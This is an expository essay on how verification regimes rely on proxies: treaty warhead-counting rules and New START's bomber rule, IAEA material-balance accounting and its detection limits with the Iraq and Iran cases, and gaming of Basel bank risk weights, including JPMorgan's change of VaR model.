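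Aircraft posed a similar problem, because a bomber and a tanker can share an airframe. SALT II required "functionally related observable differences", visible features that show whether an aircraft can do a heavy bomber's job, such as the presence or absence of bomb-bay doors. Other markers only had to be visible. The US Air Force added curved fairings, called strakelets, to the wing roots of B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. Strakelets were easier to fake, because a bomber without them could still carry cruise missiles, whereas an aircraft without bomb-bay doors would have to be rebuilt before it could drop bombs.

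The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both sides largely kept to it until 1986. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 took the counting rules further and added extensive inspections. It attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes this as counting missiles and bombers "associated with" a certain number of warheads. An American Trident II missile counted as eight warheads even if it carried four. The treaty also limited the combined throw-weight of each side's missiles, the load they could send towards a target, to 3,600 metric tons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. Removing warheads does not change throw-weight, so it measures what a force could carry later.

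New START, which took effect in February 2011, instead counted the warheads each missile actually carried. The *New START Treaty* does this by counting re-entry vehicles, the shells that each hold one warhead. Each side was limited to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. Inspectors at a base chose a missile, and the hosts exposed its front end, with covers hiding the design of the re-entry vehicles. The inspectors then counted the re-entry vehicles and compared the number with what the hosts had declared.

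Under New START, each side could make ten visits a year to check declared warhead counts, and eight more to storage and dismantlement sites. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors chose ten missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one false declaration would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If only one missile in a hundred were overloaded, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. A few inspections can therefore deter large-scale cheating, but they are likely to miss cheating on a small scale.

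Counting actual loads made the figures more accurate but also easier to change. Under START I, a Trident with four warheads counted as eight, so adding four more would not have changed the total. Under New START it counted as four, and its empty places were a reserve outside the warhead limit. The limits on launchers were a *backstop*, a second and usually cruder rule that reduces the damage when the main indicator fails. Even if a country filled every empty place on its missiles, it could not build an unlimited number of new ones.

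### One bomber, one warhead

New START made an exception for bombers, counting each as one warhead. Hans Kristensen (2010), a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, called this a "fake" counting rule, since American and Russian bombers could carry between six and twenty weapons each. A country with 60 bombers carrying 16 weapons each would have 960 bomber weapons, but they would count as only 60 toward the treaty's limit of 1,550. It could then deploy another 1,490 warheads on missiles, for a total of 2,450, while declaring 1,550.

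Kristensen applied the rule to the forces of 2010 and found that it lowered the American count from 2,100 warheads to about 1,650 and the Russian count from 2,600 to about 1,740. The rule left out 1,310 warheads in total, more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan then had combined. Critics of the treaty also used this undercount. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all.

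American officials told Kristensen that they had wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but Russia would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. He still asked why New START counted each bomber as one warhead. START I had counted some American bombers as ten. Under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which came between them and had a limit of 2,200 warheads, the United States counted the weapons loaded on its bombers or stored at their bases. A hypothetical base with 22 bombers and 200 weapons would count as 22 warheads under New START, 200 under the American method for the Moscow Treaty, and 220 under START I if each bomber counted as ten.

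| Counting rule | Count with 200 weapons at the base | Count after 150 go to a distant depot |
|---|---|---|
| START I, ten per bomber | 220 | 220 |
| Moscow Treaty as the United States applied it | 200 | 50 |
| New START, one per bomber | 22 | 22 |

The Moscow Treaty count is the only one of the three that falls when weapons are moved away from the bombers, and the United States moved large numbers into central storage while the treaty was in force. This did more than lower the count, because weapons in a distant depot take longer to load, but no warhead had to be destroyed. The Moscow Treaty count was the most realistic of the three, but the treaty had no verification rules of its own, so the other side had no agreed means of checking it.

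The bomber rule has a military justification. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and its crew can turn back, so it is less useful than a missile for a surprise attack on the other side's nuclear forces. If the aim is to prevent such an attack, a bomber's weapons should count for less. But the discount, though meant to favour slower weapons, also allows more missile warheads unless a separate limit applies to missiles, as it did in START I. In the example above, counting all 960 bomber weapons would leave room for only 590 missile warheads, and the one-per-bomber rule adds room for 900 more.

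### What the limits achieved

In 1990 each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads under START I's counting rules, and by the end of 2001 each was below the treaty's limit of 6,000. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, says that agreements before New START helped reduce the world's nuclear arsenal by more than 80 per cent from its Cold War peak. The agreements can't be credited with all of that reduction, because the Cold War had ended and both governments had reasons to cut anyway.

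Actions that governments took only because of a rule are better evidence of the treaties' own effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that New START left each American missile submarine with 20 missiles instead of the original 24. Across fourteen submarines, that is 56 fewer launch tubes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia is thought to have removed warheads from several types of missile to stay within the limits. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum.

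These cuts are partly reversible. New START did not require either side to destroy any warheads, and in 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening the submarine tubes.

The value of the inspections and data exchanges also became clearer once they stopped. Inspections halted when the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The US State Department, relying on its own intelligence, still had "high confidence" that Russia did nothing large-scale above the limits in 2024, but it could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites and other remote methods were enough to exclude a large violation, but determining whether a country with 1,549 declared warheads is two over the limit requires inspectors on site.

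### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers without a binding limit on their strategic forces for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the United States let the treaty lapse without answering and said it wanted a better one. The United States later rejected the offer. Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, so a stated intention has replaced numbers that inspectors used to check.

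Half a year later the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), quoted a source as saying that the two governments were not in dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals. In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

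No large build-up has followed so far. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in March that Russia had about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed and appeared to remain below the old limits. Their figure exceeds 1,550 partly because it includes about 200 weapons at bomber bases, which the treaty's bomber rule counted differently. They warn that such estimates will become less reliable, because analysts used to derive them from the treaty's published totals. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January and said it expects the long decline to reverse as dismantlement slows and deployment speeds up.

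Either side could now add warheads without building more missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could put about 400 more on its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 more on its submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Adding the warheads would take years for land-based missiles and months for submarines. The United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and New START counted bomber weapons more loosely than any others.

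### What can be checked and what matters

Over these decades, the two sides needed more access each time they improved what they counted. They could count silos by satellite, and tracking test flights gave them an upper figure for the warheads on each type of missile. Counting the warheads actually on a missile meant letting foreign officers onto the base, and Russia refused the further step of opening its bomber bunkers. Governments have reason to hesitate, because access that reassures an opponent may also help it choose targets.

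Some weapons have no convenient indicator. Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms control official, criticised New START for leaving out shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States. Kristensen and colleagues put the Russian number at about 1,794, with low confidence. Nearly all the missiles, aircraft and ships that would deliver these weapons can also carry conventional ones, so counting launchers would greatly overstate the nuclear force. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar overlap by judging chemicals by their intended purpose, but an aircraft's purpose can change when its crew loads a different bomb. A treaty covering these weapons would probably have to count the warheads themselves in storage, which neither side has ever routinely allowed the other to do.

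Inspectors are unlikely to return soon, even for the weapons that New START covered. One proposal, co-written by an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, would have states help one another monitor missiles and bombers by satellite. This could verify the number of launchers and the location of bombers, which would be better than having no limit at all. But it would also return the two countries to roughly the indicator they used in 1972, although both now have missiles with room for more warheads.

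## Nuclear safeguards and the question of a state's intentions

The treaties on warships and missiles limited weapons that governments admitted to having. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promised never to make nuclear weapons but kept the right to nuclear energy. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so whether a programme is lawful depends largely on its purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members keep their promises, cannot inspect a purpose, so it measures uranium and plutonium in a system known as safeguards.

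The rules still define the offence by purpose. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes diversion, under the standard agreement, as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find plutonium missing do not have to prove that anyone wanted a bomb. The agreement also lets a state take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, if the state declares that it will not use the material to make weapons. While the material is out of safeguards, inspectors rely largely on that declaration instead of measurements.

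### A bomb's worth of material

The basic unit of safeguards is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, but a bomb can be made with less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

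Inspectors also have deadlines for noticing a loss of material, which depend on how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Edwin Lyman, 2005) gives the IAEA's usual goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | One month |
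| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Less enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are based on the assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The IAEA made a similar assumption about every country in the inspection rules it drew up between 1988 and 1995, so a trusted government and a distrusted one with the same plutonium were due the same inspections. Even so, the one-month deadline for noticing a loss is longer than the week or so needed to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, so a well-prepared state could finish the parts before the deadline.

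### What a 1 per cent error hides

To find out whether anything is missing, a plant operator takes stock and inspectors check the result. The calculation is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". A plant that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg should have 250 kg left. If the operator finds 244 kg, the MUF is 6 kg.

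Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in a store of sealed fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count the assemblies. Some MUF is normal at a reprocessing plant, which chops up spent fuel and dissolves it in acid to extract the plutonium. Solution stays behind in pipes, powder sticks to equipment, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects the material balance at such a plant to have a standard error of about 1 per cent.

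In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated what a 1 per cent error in measuring plutonium would mean at the large plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho, and Lyman repeats the calculation. The plant would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing nearly eight tonnes of plutonium, so the error would be about 75 kg, or more than nine significant quantities.

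Inspectors must decide how large a MUF should raise an alarm. The IAEA's standard was a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the MUF will exceed 1.645 standard errors by chance in 5 per cent of years, so the alarm threshold is 123 kg. A loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above that threshold to set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time, so the smallest loss that meets the standard is 3.29 standard errors, or 246 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities.

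A lower alarm level catches more losses but also produces more false alarms. The chances below follow from the same assumptions.

| Plutonium actually missing | Chance of an alarm set at 123 kg | Chance of an alarm set at 50 kg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 8 kg | 6 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 80 kg | 28 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 246 kg | 95 per cent | Over 99 per cent |

With the alarm threshold set at 123 kg, losing 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, raises the chance of an alarm by only one percentage point. To detect that loss with 95 per cent confidence, inspectors would have to accept a false alarm in about 94 per cent of years with no loss.

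Lyman thinks the IAEA should accept more false alarms, as airline passengers have since the attacks of September 2001. But a guard can search a passenger in a few minutes, whereas a plutonium discrepancy can take years to resolve, as several of Lyman's own examples show.

The IAEA once used a weaker goal at large plants, which was to detect a loss of 3.3 per cent of the plutonium they handled in a year. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1995), in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, notes that a plant could meet this goal after losing well over one significant quantity. The IAEA dropped the weaker goal when it revised its criteria in 1991, although the original goal still could not be met. Lyman suspects that the change partly served to hide an embarrassment. That would fit Goodhart's remark that authorities want to show success against the numbers they set.

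### Missing plutonium in practice

At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where workers handled the material. The instrument for measuring the powder had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of 8 kg. The operator resisted cutting the boxes open until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

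At Sellafield in England, an audit published in February 2005 found 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, and the operator defended its methods as best practice. In May the public learned that a pipe at the site had been leaking for months, releasing solution that contained about 190 kg of plutonium. The safeguards staff were the first to notice, about eight months after the leak began. Lyman does not suggest that anyone stole plutonium in either case. Innocent explanations like these make a large amount of unaccounted-for material less alarming, which would help a government that intended to divert some.

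Inspectors supplement the balance with cameras and seals, and they check a plant's design for hidden pipes, since plutonium has to leave by some physical route. They can also close the balance more often. If the error stayed at 1 per cent of the amount processed, a monthly balance at Rokkasho would detect a sudden loss of about 20 kg, though small thefts spread over a year would still be hard to detect. To interpret frequent balances, inspectors need to know the plant's normal variation. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an operator could distort this baseline by adding and removing material at random during the calibration period, so that later losses would look normal. The IAEA planned to compare the results with those of similar plants, but there were very few.

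### Iraq's second programme

A material balance covers only the material a government has declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before 1991, inspectors visited its declared nuclear fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the accounts in order. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had been enriching uranium, mainly with electromagnets, at sites it had never declared. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists a small reprocessing laboratory there as a violation.

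Iraq's declared accounts were correct, so more precise accounting would not have exposed the magnets. Its safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, declared or not, but in practice inspectors had checked whether the declaration was accurate and had done little to find out whether it was complete.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to build a bomb within months, using highly enriched uranium extracted from the declared reactor fuel that inspectors had been checking. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Iraq had accounted for the fuel correctly for years, but that did not guarantee what the government would do with it once it felt threatened.

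### Looking for what a state has not declared

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as accurate, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol gives the agency information about its uranium mines, nuclear research and relevant manufacturing. Inspectors can visit sites at short notice, including places where the state has declared no nuclear material. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, because a few particles of enriched uranium may be evidence of work that the state did not declare.

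The agency later began to plan its inspections around the whole country instead of one plant at a time. Its analysts listed the technically plausible ways a state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material in a form suitable for a weapon. One path is to take declared spent fuel, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden workshop. Inspectors then look for signs of each step. The IAEA's glossary specifies that this analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of the paths.

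The IAEA considers six factors when it adapts its inspections to a country, including the country's technical abilities and how well it has cooperated. The agency insists that these factors are objective, partly because Russia and other governments had objected that a tailored approach might introduce political bias. Cooperation comes close to a test of good faith, but the agency judges it by conduct, such as whether reports arrive on time and whether inspectors get access.

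The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities if the country has the Additional Protocol in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden nuclear work. According to figures from the early 2020s on the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the agency reached this conclusion for 72 countries. For another 60, it was still checking for undeclared work and could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. It reached the same limited conclusion for 45 countries without the protocol. The protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it.

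The narrower conclusions can be accurate and still reveal little about a state's weapons. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's finding for 2024 that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does. All three are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency inspects only the items listed in their agreements.

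### Iran's stockpile and its leaders' decision

Inspectors could measure Iran's most worrying material quite well, but governments still disagreed about what it was for. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. Enriching it to 4 per cent for a power station means removing about 825 of the other atoms, and reaching 60 per cent means removing about 988. Removing only four more brings it to 90 per cent, the level usually associated with weapons.

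A 2015 agreement limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which no other country without nuclear weapons was doing. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

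American intelligence agencies nevertheless judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building one, and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also called the stockpile unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In June President Trump said he did not care what she had said, and that Iran was very close to having a weapon. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and American bombers joined in nine days later. That week the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

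People who saw the stockpile as the danger could fully accept the intelligence judgement. The IAEA estimates that making bomb parts from highly enriched uranium compounds takes one to three weeks. Enriching further from 60 per cent would add little time, so a leader could change his mind and have the material ready before foreign spies found out. Iraq's crash programme was a precedent for such a sudden decision. Iran also had no convincing civilian need for so much uranium at 60 per cent.

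The opposing argument is that intent was decisive. Iran had held enough of this material for a bomb since 2022, and as far as American intelligence could tell, it had chosen not to make one. The stockpile may have been mainly a bargaining chip in its talks with Washington. On this view, an attack might persuade Iran's leaders that they needed a bomb after all.

In terms of Singer's formula, the first group worried about high capability and the second was reassured by low intent. The second view better explains Iran's restraint up to 2025. The first is better advice for a government that would have only a few weeks' warning, although that does not mean bombing was the best response.

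### After the strikes

The strikes reduced Iran's capability, but they also ended the inspections that had measured it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

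The IAEA could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's stockpile, so the figure of 440.9 kg still dated from the day the war began. The agency aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, but it had not verified the stockpile for seventeen months. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

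*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran cited security concerns. Its nuclear sites had come under attack again in the war that began in February 2026, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). A government hiding a weapons programme would keep inspectors out, but so might one that feared another attack. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of hostile intent than it would be in peacetime.

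### How governments judge intentions

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) studied how governments judge an adversary's intentions. She examined American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany. She used interviews and more than 30,000 documents to compare three explanations. The first is that observers judge an adversary by its military strength. The second is that they judge it by actions that burden it or put it at risk, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. Her evidence best supported the third, that observers pay attention to different signals depending on their expectations and their jobs.

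Intelligence services relied mainly on military strength to judge intentions. An American estimate from 1979 predicted that Soviet leaders would seek political advantage as their military superiority grew. Agencies that rated Soviet forces more highly also expected more aggressive behaviour. Yarhi-Milo argues that the services rely on military strength because they spend most of their effort tracking weapons and so know them best. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". An error about weapons can therefore lead to an error about intent. American agencies overestimated Soviet forces in the 1980s, which contributed to their overstating Soviet hostility.

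Political leaders seldom mentioned the weapons. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but left out Soviet military capabilities. Brzezinski saw the Soviet intervention in Ethiopia in 1978 as part of a grand design, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw it as opportunism. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 convinced Carter, but not Vance, that Soviet aims were expansionist. Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that June and believed they understood each other, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal.

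Reagan changed his mind in the opposite direction. The costly Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan influenced him, but so did his four summits with Mikhail Gorbachev, whom he came to regard as a friend. His former defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, knew of the withdrawal and still believed that Soviet aims were aggressive. Weinberger did not treat its cost as informative, and a costly signal of the kind Spence described works only if the recipient does.

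Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, and all of them served Western democracies facing authoritarian states. Trump's response to Gabbard fits her finding, reported in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with her, that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations. Her findings on intelligence services fit the Iranian case less well, because in 2025 the American agencies reported no decision to build a bomb even though Iran's stockpile was at a record high. This may be because the agencies were answering a narrower question. A decision to build a weapon requires orders, money and people, which spies can look for, whereas a general wish to expand may leave no such evidence.

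## Bank capital ratios and the score for systemically important banks

Bank supervisors can see much more than nuclear inspectors can, because they can read a bank's accounts, question its staff and demand its internal records. But they still have to judge the bank's ability to survive future losses by a proxy, the ratio of capital to assets. International rules have relied on this ratio since 1988, long enough for banks to adapt to several versions and for regulators to respond.

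### Equal loans, unequal capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to pay back, mainly money from shareholders and past profits. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million, using €92 million of deposits and €8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If the loss is €10 million, the bank owes more than it owns.

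The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes standards that have no legal force until its members adopt them. Its 1988 accord, Basel I, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their *risk-weighted assets*. Each loan is multiplied by a percentage, its risk weight, which depends on the kind of borrower. Loans to most rich countries' governments had a weight of zero.

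| Loan of €100 million to | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government | 0 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| Homebuyers | 50 per cent | €50 million | €4 million |
| A company | 100 per cent | €100 million | €8 million |

These weights required too much capital for safe loans and too little for risky ones, because loans to a profitable multinational and to a company close to bankruptcy both counted at 100 per cent. Suppose that, after costs and average losses, €100 million lent to the multinational earns €0.4 million a year and the same sum lent to the weak company earns €1.6 million. Each loan requires €8 million of capital, so shareholders earn a return of 5 per cent on the first and 20 per cent on the second. A bank that moves its lending towards weak companies therefore earns more and becomes more likely to fail, while its capital ratio stays the same.

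Banks also exploited the accord's wording. It required no capital for a promise to lend for up to one year, so they sold companies 364-day credit lines. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* notes that Basel II later counted 20 per cent of such a promise as a loan.

### Letting banks estimate their own risk

Basel II, published in 2004, tried to make the proxy more accurate. Large banks could replace the fixed weights with estimates from their own statistical models, if their supervisor approved the models. The bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year, and the Committee's formula converts that probability into a capital requirement.

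The formula is meant to cover losses in a year so bad that it should happen only once in a thousand years. For companies with a 1 per cent chance of default, it puts the default rate in such a year at about 14 per cent. If the bank loses 45 per cent of what it lent to each company that defaults, it loses 0.14 × 0.45, or 6.3 per cent, of its total lending to these companies. Interest income should already cover the average year's loss of 0.45 per cent, which leaves 5.9 per cent. An adjustment for a loan lasting two and a half years raises this to 7.4 per cent.

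| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | €2.4 million |
| 0.5 per cent | €5.6 million |
| 1 per cent | €7.4 million |
| 2 per cent | €9.2 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a loan's yearly probability of default from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent reduces the capital it must hold against the loan by a quarter. A supervisor would have trouble proving the lower estimate wrong, because in a portfolio of 200 such loans the difference is between two defaults a year and one, and chance could hide that for a long time.

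Since 1996, the Committee had allowed banks to use internal models for the assets they trade. These models produced a figure called *value at risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If the 99 per cent VaR for one day is $100 million, losses should exceed $100 million on one day in a hundred, but VaR does not measure by how much. A position with a 0.9 per cent chance of losing $1 billion and a 99.1 per cent chance of a small profit has a 99 per cent VaR of zero. The Committee's newer trading rules instead use the average of the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes, which for this position would be a loss of about $360 million.

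### Lower estimates and more defaults

Germany introduced the Basel II models in 2007, and its banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used this gradual change to compare loans whose capital requirements depended on a bank's own estimates with loans that still had standard weights. They had records of individual loans from the German central bank, so they could see what a bank had predicted and which borrowers later defaulted.

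Behn and colleagues' earlier working paper reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than other loans but higher rates of default and loss. Banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that they knew these borrowers were riskier than the regulatory figures indicated. The published version adds that the underreporting was larger at banks with more to gain from it.

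The study covers a financial crisis, when even an honest forecast would probably have been too low. But the crisis hit both groups of loans, so it does not explain why the group with the lower risk weights had more defaults, or why banks charged those borrowers more. This is about as clear as evidence of gaming can be for a proxy that depends on the regulated party's own estimates.

Data from other countries fit the German result, though they are less detailed. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 OECD countries and found that risk-weighted assets fell as a share of total assets once a supervisor had approved a bank's models. The reform was meant to produce some decline, since a good model should show that some loans are safer than the old weights implied. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that neither better measurement nor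 a change in what the banks held can account for all of it. Their column on the same research, *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, compares banks that authorities had to rescue or close between 2007 and 2010 with banks that needed neither. The two groups' average risk weights were much harder to tell apart after the models were introduced than before.

### JPMorgan's new formula

The best-known case of a changed model comes from JPMorgan Chase. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. In December 2011 senior executives told the office to shrink this portfolio to reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets before Basel III (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick 2014, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*). They also told the traders to keep the cost low and to preserve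 the chance of profiting from unexpected bankruptcies. Selling would have been expensive, so the traders bought positions meant to offset the existing ones. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio's net size had tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its limit on value at risk (VaR). At the end of that month the bank switched to a new model, which cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. Part of the reduction came from a spreadsheet error. The bank's own inquiry found that the spreadsheet divided a change in prices by the sum of two figures instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The bank returned to the old model in May and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The office's credit derivatives portfolio lost at least $6.2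 billion.

The spreadsheet error may have been unintentional, but some staff were openly discussing how to bring the numbers down. One of the bank's quantitative engineers sent an email about rearranging its risk models to suit the capital rules. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade journal, reports that a colleague then phoned to warn him of "a bit of sensitivity around this topic". JPMorgan admitted mistakes but said its senior managers had acted in good faith.

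The lower VaR removed one reason to stop trading, though it did not itself cause any losses. Other indicators were giving warnings at the time. Senate investigators found that the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate report slams JPMorgan for risky trades* (2013) recounts that executives missed many warning signs and that the bank's federal regulator failed to investigate properly. The traders described their positions as a hedge, and such claims about purpose matter under the Volcker rule on banks' own trading. By early 2013 the bank had used at least four VaR models for the portfolio in little over a year, according to a press report quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*. These changes made its quarterly figures hard to compare.

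### The case for a simple ratio

*The dog and the frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, argues that simple rules can work better than complex ones when the world is hard to predict. Its example is a dog, which can catch a frisbee without solving the equations of its flight, by running so that the angle at which it sees the frisbee stays roughly constant. The Basel capital rules grew from 30 pages in Basel I to 616 in Basel III. Estimating a model with thousands of parameters requires a long history of crises, which banks rarely have.

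Their preferred alternative was the *leverage ratio*, which is capital divided by total assets, without risk weights. They studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, comparing those that failed or needed rescue in the crisis with those that survived. The survivors' leverage ratios were significantly higher, by 1.2 percentage points on average, but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

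Most of the world had no binding leverage rule before 2008, so banks outside the United States had little regulatory reason to manage the ratio but strong reason to manage their risk weights. Goodhart's law would predict that the ignored measure would remain more reliable, and that it would become less reliable once regulators began to enforce it. The comparison is good evidence that risk weights had deteriorated as a measure, but weaker evidence of how a leverage ratio would perform in their place.

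The leverage ratio's advantage as a simple measure also depends on the risk of a crisis. *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2020), a separate analysis of bank failures from 2007 to 2010, found that the leverage ratio predicted failure more reliably for banks under Basel II when that risk was high, while the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor when it was low.

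### How an unweighted ratio can mislead

Under a leverage ratio of 3 per cent, €100 million of government bonds and €100 million of loans to weak companies each require €3 million of capital. A bank constrained only by this rule has an incentive to sell the bonds and make the loans. Basel I created the same incentive within each of its risk categories, and the leverage ratio puts all assets in a single category. Such a rule hurts institutions with the safest assets most. British building societies have an interest in the question because they mainly lend to homebuyers, and the Building Societies Association told the authorities that the leverage ratio should be a cross-check on risk-weighted capital instead of a parallel set of requirements.

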